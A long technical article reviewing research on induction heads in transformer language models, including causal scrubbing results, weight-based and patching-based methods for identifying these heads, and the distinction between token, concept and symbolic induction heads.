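Their first hypothesis was the textbook circuit. The queries depend only on the current token, the keys only on what the previous-token head reads from the token before, and the values only on the token at the target. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap. Tested together, they recovered 35%. The researchers then loosened the hypothesis in steps:

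| What the hypothesis allows the induction heads to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook circuit only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
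| As in the third row, but with three heads treated as always attending to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As in the fifth row, with exceptions for the previous-token head, for keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three, as we would expect if errors in the three parts were roughly independent. This helps explain why three partly correct claims give such a low joint figure.

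The steps are more informative than the totals. The first step added 27 points without changing the rule that the current token is matched against earlier predecessors. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads have learned to use this changed representation, which the textbook hypothesis had removed from their input. The gain therefore has more to do with how the model encodes tokens than with what the induction heads do with them.

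The second step added 14 points and does alter the rule, because it lets the heads match on more than one token. For example, the name "Dursley" is three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", and a head at "urs" can also match on the preceding "D".

The later rows deal with first-layer heads whose attention depends on the text. Three of them attend to every copy of the current token. All copies have the same embedding, so the result is nearly the same as attending to the current token alone, and the fifth row shows that treating the heads as if they did so lowers the figure for the queries by only one point. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. After an apostrophe it tends to attend to the word before the apostrophe, so that "ve" in "I've" attends to "I", and at a full stop it attends more to the full stop itself.

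### What "recovered loss" means

The researchers concluded that their first hypothesis was "quite incorrect". Yet the 35% figure did not surprise them, and when they asked some of the people who wrote the 2022 paper to guess it, the guesses were roughly right. People who knew the circuit well evidently never thought of the hypothesis as a full description. Olsson and colleagues present the previous-token version as the most basic form of an induction head and mention the longer matches in the same paragraph.

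So the disagreement is less about the number than about what it means. A low figure could belong to an explanation that has the main idea right and lacks details, or to one that covers a small part of what the heads do. There is no agreed threshold for telling these apart, and the way of computing the percentage makes it hard to set one. The formula is:

recovered loss = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

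The percentage recovered depends on the baseline. In the induction experiment, the baseline was the model with unrelated text fed to two heads, and a recovery of 35% corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. *Causal scrubbing*, which sets out the general method, uses a much harsher baseline in its appendix, where the researcher shuffles the correct answers so that they no longer match the model's outputs. If that baseline had a loss of 1.16, the same scrubbed loss of 0.194 would count as a 97% recovery. *Causal scrubbing* warns in the same appendix that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100% and is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

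A companion experiment by Redwood shows that a high recovery percentage can be misleading. In a model that checks whether brackets balance, a hypothesis that recovered more than 70% of the loss by the harsher baseline still had a loss of 1.22. Assigning every input the same probability would have given a lower loss of 0.573.

A wrong hypothesis can also score highly if its errors cancel, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples. If scrubbing lowers the loss on one input from 1.0 to 0.5 and raises it on another from 1.0 to 1.5, the average is unchanged and the hypothesis appears to recover all of the model's performance. Causal scrubbing also cannot detect whether a hypothesis is specific enough to be useful.

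The results suggest that, in the two-layer model, the match between the current token and an earlier predecessor is at the core of what these heads do, since most of the refinements add to it and none replaces it. But the two-head circuit is too simple a description of them, even in a model with no MLPs. The experiment provides little evidence about what else the heads do, because the researchers chose tokens where induction helps, and the recovered share fell when they measured the loss on all tokens. They expected the heads to do other things as well.

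### Why the circuit does not come with the label

The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues checked their behavioural scores against the weights only in small attention-only models. They also plotted the trace for their full-scale models, but did not show that it tracks the behavioural scores in those models.

Olsson and colleagues could not trace the circuit in any model with MLPs, because MLPs are not linear. In an attention-only model, a researcher who holds the attention patterns fixed can multiply the weights from a token to a key into one matrix. An MLP's effect on one part of a vector depends on the rest of that vector, so no single matrix describes it. Depth also makes tracing harder, because a head in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B could read the output of any of 992 earlier heads.

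Given this, it is surprising that Olsson and colleagues (2022) rate their mechanistic evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as "strong" for small models with MLPs, since they could not trace the mechanism in those models. They take the behaviour as given and argue that a head that searches the context for earlier examples and copies what came next must help in at least some cases. The argument is reasonable, but it would hold equally well for any circuit that produced the behaviour.

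A high score on random tokens therefore does not tell a researcher how a head works, though accounts of induction heads often assume that high-scoring heads in large models use the circuit found in toy models. A high-scoring head in the 28th layer of a model with ten billion parameters might use a previous-token head, a longer match or a mechanism that nobody has described. The textbook circuit was an incomplete explanation even in two-layer models, so it would be optimistic to assume that it explains a head this deep.

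A head that implements the circuit will normally pass the random-token test, because it matches and copies tokens regardless of what they are. This inference is safer than inferring the circuit from a passed test.

Olsson and colleagues find that their measurements look alike in models of every size with more than one layer, and they ask why the measurements don't show a change if the mechanism changes as models get larger. But nearly all of those measurements concern behaviour, and two mechanisms with the same behaviour would look alike on them, as the two routes to "river" do. The similarity makes a shared mechanism more plausible, although behavioural measurements don't test for one.

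### Checks in larger models

More recent work has approached large models from two sides, through the weights and through the removal of individual heads. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, asks what can be learned about a head without running the model at all. The method applies to models with rotary position encoding, where the score between two positions depends on the distance Δ between them. Bento splits a head's query-key matrix into a part that stays the same at every distance, G(0), and a part that changes with distance, P(Δ). The measure, ρ, is their relative size:

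ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

The distances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A head with a low ρ computes nearly the same score for two tokens however far apart they are. Induction heads should have a low ρ, because the earlier occurrence of a token can be anywhere in the text.

Bento compared ρ with induction scores measured on repeated random sequences in four models. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking heads by ρ exactly reverses their ranking by induction score.

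| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

These correlations are substantial for a number computed without data, but they are too weak to identify induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 307, only ten of which are the heads in question. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, because ρ measures what a head can do rather than what it does.

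ρ is not a check of the circuit either, because it covers only the query-key side of a single head. It contains no information about copying or about which earlier heads supply the keys. A duplicate-token head also has to match tokens at any distance, so it should have a low ρ too. Bento predicts the behavioural label from the weights, but the mechanism behind that label remains open.

The second approach gets closer to a circuit. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) examines how induction heads behave when a token has had several successors, using three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The test sequences consist of chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". Here "c" is followed by "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so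 attending to every earlier successor of "c" does not determine which one a head should copy.

The induction heads were identified by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens, as in the behavioural test. Some of these heads, mostly in earlier layers, kept attending to successors from any chunk. Others, in later layers, came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on.

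To find out how, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to predict whether the current chunk is of the same type as the one before. For several heads, the classifier was more than 90% accurate. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was head 13-4 (head 4 in layer 13, counting from zero). Its attention pattern is that of a plain previous-token head.

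They then deleted head 13-4 and examined an induction head in the next layer, 14-3. On the textbook account, an induction head that loses its previous-token head should no longer find successors. Head 14-3 still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose successors from the right chunk.

A previous-token head this deep in a model can do more than one in a toy model, because the position it reads from already holds the output of 13 layers. It may copy a summary of the recent context along with the previous token. Saanum and colleagues suggest something similar, with a chain of such heads moving information forward one position at a time. Head 14-3 presumably gets its basic record of the previous token from another head, which they do not identify.

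Saanum and colleagues describe their result as a complete mechanistic account, which seems too strong. They did not trace the connection between the two heads through the weights, so K-composition remains an inference from the effect of the deletion. The classifier shows that a head's output contains information about the chunks, but not that later heads use it. Broader deletions give more convincing evidence that they do. Removing all the heads from which the classifier could identify the chunk type with more than 85% accuracy sharply worsened the models' predictions and the induction heads' choice of successors, while removing the same number of other heads did much less harm. Saanum and colleagues repeated some of their experiments in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B, and report the same pattern.

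## What high-scoring heads do on ordinary text

The random-token test repeats long strings exactly, which ordinary text rarely does, so a head that passes the test may do something quite different on a news article or a novel. Olsson and colleagues hoped that the heads that copy random tokens would also handle more abstract patterns, because they could then account for far more of in-context learning than copying alone could.

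### Three heads in a large model

Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They describe three, all of which also show prefix matching and copying on random tokens:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

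The literal copying head was tested on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, with the opening sentences pasted in again at the end. It predicts repeats of "Dursley", "Potters" and the phrase "a small son", and then all of the pasted sentences. Each time, it attends back to the earlier instance.

Copying can also make predictions worse on text like this. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the same paragraph before and after the stage of training when induction heads form. The model became better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

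The translation head was run on the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then French, then German. In the French and German versions, it attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. The languages differ in word order and token count, so the distance back to that word varies, and a head that always attended a fixed distance back would miss it.

A copying score of 0.20 is low for a head presented as an example of an induction head. The head still favours the token it attends to, since a head that raised every token equally would score close to −1. But a rule that requires heads to rank high on copying, like the 95th-percentile rule that Chen and colleagues applied to Llama, could easily exclude it.

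Olsson and colleagues also noticed that in the translations, the head does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, even when it attends to the right word. It still helps on balance, and they guess that later layers need to process its output further. The copying score would miss this indirect contribution.

The test for the template-matching head uses lines that each contain two words and a label. A month and an animal get the label 0, a month and a fruit get 1, a colour and an animal get 2, and a colour and a fruit get 3, as in "June lion: 0" and "purple frog: 2". The model has to predict the label at each colon. Matching the colon doesn't help because every line has one, and matching the last word can mislead. After "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different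 label. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention goes to the correct positions. A head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there.

In both the web and PDF versions, the paper's table of scores places the template head in layer 8, but the text places it in layer 26. The discrepancy matters because the easiest explanation for the translation head's low copying score is its early position, with more than thirty layers after it. If the template head is in layer 8, only one layer later, its copying score of 0.69 shows that an early head can still affect the logits directly.

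The two heads may also differ because their tasks require different outputs. The template head has to recognise an abstract category, but the label it needs to predict is the digit it attends to, so literal copying is enough. The translation head has to contribute to predicting a different word in another language, and an OV circuit suited to that would probably raise the attended word's logit less.

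All three heads are hand-picked. Olsson and colleagues call them anecdotal and rate the argument based on these examples as showing only "plausibility". They say they came across many heads that can translate, but they do not report how many they checked or how much worse the model performs without them. The examples show that a single head can do both literal and abstract matching, but not how common such heads are.

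### Why one head might do both

One explanation is that these heads run a general algorithm, "find something similar and complete the pattern", of which copying is a special case, since the most similar token is an identical one. As Olsson and colleagues point out, translating English into English is the same as copying it. If so, literal and abstract matching are the same computation. When a text contains both an exact match and an approximate one, the head should usually attend more to the exact match. Interfering with the matching should also damage both copying and translation.

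Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the two behaviours may take different paths through the model. The residual stream contains the token embeddings and everything earlier layers have added. A head could match identical tokens using the embeddings, and match meanings using later representations in which an English word and its French translation lie close together. They describe the literal path as including only induction heads, a slight simplification because the usual circuit also needs a previous-token head. If this explanation is right, disrupting the outputs of the early MLPs should remove the translation but leave most of the copying.

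These two accounts are hard to distinguish, because a head could apply one matching rule to both kinds of input. Both also assume that the same head does the literal and the abstract work. Later research on "concept induction heads", which copy meanings instead of tokens, suggests that different heads may often do them.

On a third account, copying is a fallback. A head may do complicated processing on ordinary text, using grammar, topic and other cues that random tokens lack. When the tokens are random, repetition is the only useful pattern left, so the head copies. In that case, a high score would be weak evidence of what a head usually does, and two heads with equal scores could do unrelated things. A repeated phrase in real text should normally trigger copying on the first two accounts, but not necessarily on this one, because the other cues would still be there.

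### Four heads in one sentence

GPT-2 small is a better test of these ideas, because the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in *Interpretability in the Wild* handles a task in ordinary English. The task is to complete sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name, here "Mary", in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

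To check the heads they had identified as induction heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, showing it each sequence twice. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, counting from zero) ranked among the top five for prefix matching, and both also copied. However, two heads with a different role in the circuit, 9.6 and 9.9, also ranked in the top 10% (about 14 of 144 heads) for both prefix matching and copying. A top-10% cut-off would therefore classify all four as induction heads.

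In the example sentence, heads 5.5 and 6.9 act at the second "John". They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as an induction head should. Their output helps by indicating that "John" has occurred before and where, rather than by copying "went" and making it more likely. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".

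Heads 9.6 and 9.9 act at the final "to". The word also appears earlier, in "went to the store", so literal induction would make them attend to "the". Instead, they attend to "Mary" and copy that name. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. Together with a third head, 10.0, they give the correct name 59% of their attention on average.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name and little about which name it is. They replaced the output of the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads with those heads' output on another sentence. If that sentence carried different information about the position of the repeated name, the model's preference for the right answer fell sharply. The drop was at least 88% as large as when they made the same kind of change to the S-inhibition heads. If only the names differed, the drop was less than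 8% as large.

The experiment treated induction and duplicate-token heads as one group, so it does not show how much the induction heads contribute on their own. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head writes a position, but they did trace how the heads find their target. Two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, affected the answer through the induction heads' keys, while no head had a significant effect through their queries. In this task, the heads therefore seem to use the standard circuit rather than the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues had seen signs of in GPT-2. Evidently, a head can use the standard circuit to find its target and still matter for something other than copying.

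The four heads are easier to tell apart by their raw scores than by their ranks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much attention each head in GPT-2 small gives to the induction target on repeated random tokens:

| Head | Role in the indirect-object task | Attention to the induction target |
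|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Induction head | 0.93 |
| 6.9 | Induction head | 0.92 |
| 7.10 | None | 0.90 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.45 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.44 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.35 |

A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the name movers, but it would not show that heads 5.5 and 6.9 serve as pointers in this task or that head 7.10, which has nearly the same score, is not part of the circuit.

The name movers fit the fallback account well. They attend to the right name in sentences that mention people, and they partly follow the repetition on random tokens, where there are no people or grammar. But they may instead copy whatever token earlier heads direct them to, with different earlier heads determining the token in each setting. They would then be general-purpose copying heads with no matching rule of their own.

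The circuit also contains two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to names as the name movers do but lower the names' logits instead of raising them. They resemble the anti-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues found in larger models and could not explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads reduce a model's loss when its main guess is wrong by making that guess less confident.

### Heads with more than one function

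The heads described so far each have one role on ordinary text and another on random tokens, but many heads probably have several roles on ordinary text alone. In a small four-layer attention-only model, one second-layer head acts as a loose previous-token head in some parts of a prompt and as an induction head in others. Its attention patterns across a larger sample of 5,000 prompts show several other behaviours, and the model's performance depends on all of them.

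Heads with multiple unrelated roles may be the norm. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small, or about 130 of the 144, are of this kind. The study examines every head with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output down into a small number of active features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. Some of the features it found respond to induction, and others to the nearby or distant context.

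That estimate depends on people judging which features belong together, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Two people could disagree about whether copying a surname and copying a phrase are one role or two. But even if the figure were much lower, "induction head" would still describe only one thing that a head can do, and deleting the head would also remove its other functions.

### Ordinary text and repeated text

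How much of the time do the best-known induction heads do anything distinctive? Adler and colleagues approached this by comparing each head with its own average. They recorded how much attention a head usually pays from one common token to another, and what it usually writes when it attends there. For a new text, these averages predict the head's output from the tokens that are present, ignoring their order. The head's deviation is

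D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

where z is the actual output, ẑ is the predicted output, and the cosine compares their directions. D is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

On ordinary web text, the deviations of GPT-2 small's induction heads rank in the bottom third of all heads. Adler and colleagues then showed the model passages of real text twice in a row and measured the deviations on the second copy. Four induction heads, 5.1, 7.2, 7.10 and 6.9, had the largest increases in the model, ranging from 0.48 to 0.64. Adler and colleagues attribute the low deviations on ordinary text to how rarely it contains the repetition these heads respond to. This agrees with the earlier work on toy models, where induction heads are nearly idle when they have nothing to match.

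The result also counts against the fallback account, at least for these four heads. They responded strongly to repetition even when the repeated passages were real text, with grammar and topics intact, so they cannot be copying only when there is nothing else in the text to use. Some high-scoring heads may fall back on induction, as the name movers seem to, while others specialize in it and are seldom active on ordinary text.

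A head that helps in the same predictable way every time has a low deviation, so low deviations do not show that induction heads contribute little to predictions on ordinary text. Deviation can also miss real use of the context. Averaged over all heads in GPT-2 small, it was 0.29 both on natural text and on random tokens with no useful repetition. Yet when Adler and colleagues shuffled the order of the context, the model's loss rose by 2.53 nats on the natural text and only 0.20 on the random tokens, so the model was clearly using word order in the natural text.

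The predictions are also limited to positions where the current token is one of the 1,000 most common, about two thirds of the total. These tokens are largely words like "the" and "of", and what followed "the" last time is a poor guide to what follows it now. They include few names and technical terms, where copying should be most useful. A fairer test would remove these heads and measure how much loss rises at positions where a rare word has just recurred.

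### Context-dependent heads that the test misses

The random-token test can also overlook heads that rely heavily on context. One way to look for them is to replace the distant part of a single head's input with unrelated text and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Some heads in GPT-2 small are sensitive to this change but have low induction scores. It is unclear what they take from the distant context. They may match patterns that never occur in random text, or they may do something unrelated to matching.

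For a second ranking, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output for a given token over many contexts before comparing it with the prediction. Averaging cancels errors that vary between contexts and leaves only systematic departures from the prediction. Induction heads ranked low when the comparison was made one position at a time, but in this ranking the induction heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 are among the top 20 of the 144 heads. However, 12 of the top 20 have induction scores of 0.06 or less.

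Not all of the 12 heads are doing in-context learning that the test missed. Five carry information about absolute position, such as where a token is in the text. Adler and colleagues could not confidently say what another three do. The remaining four appear to move content. For head 9.8, the researchers took the eight passages with the largest deviations and translated the unexpected part of the head's output into words. The words matched the topic of each passage. A sentence about the baseball player Lucas Duda, for instance, gave "Padres", "Baseball" and "MLB".

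The overlap between the two kinds of head seems to change during training. Adler and colleagues compared the deviation ranking with induction scores at 19 points in the training of Pythia-160m. The two were unrelated at first. Their correlation rose to 0.71 around the time induction heads form, then declined somewhat. Adler and colleagues attribute the decline to other context-dependent heads that develop later. If so, the random-token test finds context-dependent heads best when in-context learning first jumps, and less well in the finished model, which is the one people use.

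Head 8.3 in GPT-2 small is the most awkward case for the behavioural definition. In the passages where it deviates most, it moves content between the parallel parts of lists, repeated constructions and paired names. That sounds very much like completing a pattern by analogy, which is what induction heads do according to the 2022 thesis. Yet its induction score is 0.01, so a researcher who selected heads by the random-token test would have missed it. The interpretation rests on a handful of passages, and Adler and colleagues do not claim that it is complete or highly accurate.

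## Whether abstract matching is done by the same heads

If many heads resemble head 8.3 in GPT-2 small, the abstract matching that Olsson and colleagues attributed to induction heads may happen largely in heads that the random-token test does not identify as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' three examples cannot show whether this is true, because all three were chosen for doing both abstract matching and random-token copying. A better test would select heads by a separate score for abstract matching, then check how many of them also copy random tokens.

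In the 2022 pattern, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], the current token [A] need only resemble the earlier token [A\*] that the head matches it with, and the predicted token [B] need only resemble the token [B\*] that the head attends to. A head can be abstract in one respect and literal in the other. Several heads that researchers have since described as abstract could find their targets by literal matching, and would then differ from ordinary induction heads only in their output.

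### Copying tokens and copying words

Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation because the tokens of a word and its translation may not line up. The French for "potatoes", for instance, can take four tokens where the English takes two. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models have token induction heads, which copy the next token as in the earlier literature, and separate concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name at once. The idea comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish between sounding a word out and going directly to its meaning. For example, one patient with a brain injury, who could no longer read individual letters, read "canary" as "parrot".

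Feucht and colleagues found the two kinds of head using patching, which means running a model on two prompts and copying a head's output from one run into the other. For example, the word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The intact prompt is a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w", so the next token should be "ax". The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break, so the context no longer indicates that "ax" comes next.

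The researchers patched one head at a time, at the last random token before the final "w", and read off the probability of "ax" one position later. Averaging the increase over a set C of 1,024 names and other terms gives the head's score:

concept-copying score = (1/|C|) · Σ_c [P(c₂ with the head patched) − P(c₂ in the corrupted prompt)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the term c. A head that promotes the first token could be copying either the token or the word, so the score excludes that token. A head that makes "ax" more likely before the model has reached "w" is presumably copying the whole word.

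For the token-copying score, Feucht and colleagues put a run of random tokens in place of the term. They measured the probability of the first of these, r₁, at the patched position itself:

token-copying score = (1/|R|) · Σ_r [P(r₁ with the head patched) − P(r₁ in the corrupted prompt)]

They scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b for both jobs. If the same heads did both, the two scores should rise together, but the correlation was negative in three models and absent in Llama-3-8b. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, whereas token heads were more scattered and more often late. However, depth is not a reliable sign of a head's type, since most induction heads in the 24- and 40-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained formed in the first half of the network.

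A concept head might just copy several tokens in a row, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring how much more likely each head made the second random token. Some heads did make it more likely, but the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

All the concept-copying scores are tiny. The highest in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, for head 14.1, which means that patching this head raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The second-highest score is roughly a tenth of that. The scores are small because patching one head can hardly restore a prediction while about a thousand others still carry the corrupted input, but the ranking below first place therefore depends on very small differences.

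The ranking is more convincing because it agrees with where the heads attend. For "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", while concept heads attend to "ane", the first position at which the model has read the whole word. Feucht and colleagues scored both attention patterns. Their next-token score is a value-weighted form of prefix matching, and in Llama-2-7b it correlates with the token-copying score at 0.63. The score for the last token of the word correlates with the concept-copying score at 0.44. The token heads are therefore broadly the heads that meet the behavioural definition, although with a correlation of 0.63 the two lists could differ.

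### What each group of heads is needed for

Feucht and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked heads of each kind and tested the models on vocabulary lists. A prompt gives ten numbered words in French, for example, and then a numbered list of English translations that breaks off at the number 10. The model has to supply the last word. Other versions ask for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words, the same English words again, or the same strings of nonsense tokens. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output on ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the two removals had nearly opposite effects:

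| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Capitalising English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Removing each group of heads damages a task that removing the other spares, so the result cannot come from one group being more important. The model can still copy English words after either removal, as expected if either group can copy them. This account also predicts that removing both groups at once would stop the model from copying English words.

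The lists show abstract copying more clearly than abstract matching. The number 10 appears before the French word and again at the end of the prompt, so a head could find the right word by literal matching and then pass on its meaning. Literal matching would also work on the prompts that define the concept-copying score, because the random tokens before the word repeat exactly. A concept head may therefore match just as a token head does and differ only in which token of the word it attends to and what it writes. The 2022 claim also includes abstract matching. Anthropic's translation head works on running text, so it has to match words across languages before it can find the next one.

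The separation is also weaker for single-token words. When Feucht and colleagues controlled for length, removing concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones. Token heads may be able to help with meaning when a whole word is one token.

Removing token heads can make a model paraphrase a passage it would otherwise copy. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and let it continue. The intact model copied the sentence word for word. With the top 32 token heads removed, about 3% of its 1,024 heads, the model dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved the final image earlier. Llama-3-8b, given a short Python loop, rewrote it as a one-line list comprehension. These outputs resemble the errors of the patient who read "canary" as "parrot", and they are what one would expect if the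 route for meaning still works without the route for exact wording.

The examples are few, though, and some fit less well. Llama-3-8b was the only model whose rewritten code was equivalent to the original. Pythia-6.9b's output strayed from the sentence's meaning until the researchers reduced the number of removed heads to 16. When asked to copy an entire vocabulary list, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b produced none of its words. In the accuracy tests, the prompt already contained nine correct entries, and continuing a list is presumably easier than starting one.

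To find out what information concept heads output, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b one prompt to translate "child" from Spanish to Italian and another to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they inserted the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the outputs had carried over the meaning but not the language. The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's heads. Similar experiments with other language pairs and with Llama-3-8b gave comparable results.

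Patching function-vector heads did the reverse in some cases. Moving their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model answer in English without changing the meaning. But the same operation did not switch the Japanese–Chinese prompt to Italian. Patching function-vector heads worked best for the languages where patching concept heads worked worst. The two kinds of head seem to carry different information, but the evidence for each is strongest on different prompts.

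### Heads that do both

Some of the same results favour the 2022 claim. Every model Feucht and colleagues tested has a few heads near the top of both rankings. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 is the third-strongest token copier and also attends strongly to the ends of words. Head 13.23, a concept head, gives the next random token up to 0.20 of its value-weighted attention. It could count as an ordinary induction head under an absolute cut-off of 0.15, like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. This is close to the general algorithm Olsson and colleagues had in mind, but only a minority of the heads behave this way.

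The separation is clearest in the two Llama models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the Pythia result. They suggest that its two routes may be partly fused because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. If so, literal and abstract copying might share heads in lightly trained models and use different heads after more training. But four models that differ in many other ways are too few to test the idea.

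Training snapshots of OLMo-2-7b provide some evidence that concept heads can start out as token-copying heads. Several of the model's strongest concept heads had high token-copying scores at first and became concept heads later. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. A finished model could therefore have separate heads for literal and abstract copying even if some of its concept heads began as literal copiers. In that case, the 2022 claim would be partly right about where abstract copying comes from but wrong about which heads do it after training.

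### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Testing for abstract matching requires a task in which matching the tokens themselves doesn't help. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used sequences of three items that follow either the rule ABA or the rule ABB. A prompt might contain "iac^ilege^iac" and "ptest^yi^ptest" on separate lines and end with "ks^ixe^". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Literal induction from the final caret would suggest tokens that followed earlier carets, such as "ilege" or "ptest", but "ks" never followed one. Llama-3.1-70B got 95% of such problems right with two examples.

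Yang and colleagues argue that the model solves the task in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items in each example and record their roles, so the last "iac" is recorded as a repeat of the first item. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict the role of the missing item. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the current line and make it a more likely output.

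They found the symbolic induction heads by patching between two prompts with the same answer but different rules. One prompt ends with "ks ixe" under the rule ABA and the other with "ixe ks" under the rule ABB. The answer is "ks" in both, but it repeats the first item in one case and the second item in the other. Suppose a researcher takes a head's output at the final position of the ABB prompt and inserts it into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the token "ks", nothing should change. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer should change to "ixe". The score measures this shift:

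s = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks", with the head patched) − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks", without patching)

A similar comparison, which keeps the rule the same and swaps the tokens, identifies the retrieval heads. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had that effect only once nearly all the heads in the model were gone.

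Symbolic induction heads attend from the final caret to the last item of each earlier example. Their queries and keys mainly represent a token's position within its example, and their values mainly represent its role. The heads therefore match the end of the current example with the ends of earlier ones, and copy the role they find there. Both the matching and the copying are abstract, although position is much simpler to match than meaning. The outputs also retain some information about the tokens, but a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set.

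To compare these heads with standard induction heads, Yang and colleagues computed a prefix-matching score for every head on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens, averaged over four draws. The correlation between this score and the symbolic induction score was 0.11. They conclude that separate sets of heads carry out the two mechanisms.

A correlation that low rules out that the two jobs are generally done by the same heads, but some heads could still do both. The model has 5,120 heads, most of which probably do neither job, so a few shared heads would have little effect on the correlation. If 50 heads were simply labeled as standard induction heads and 50 as symbolic ones, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that six heads had both labels, when chance would produce fewer than one. The real scores are continuous, so this example is only a rough guide, but it shows why a count of the heads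 that rank high on both scores would be more informative.

Yang and colleagues strengthened the case by repeating the analysis in 12 more models. They found all three types of head in every model that did well on the task. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. But GPT-2 small has some of the best-studied induction heads, so having induction heads is not enough for a model to learn a rule like ABA from its prompt.

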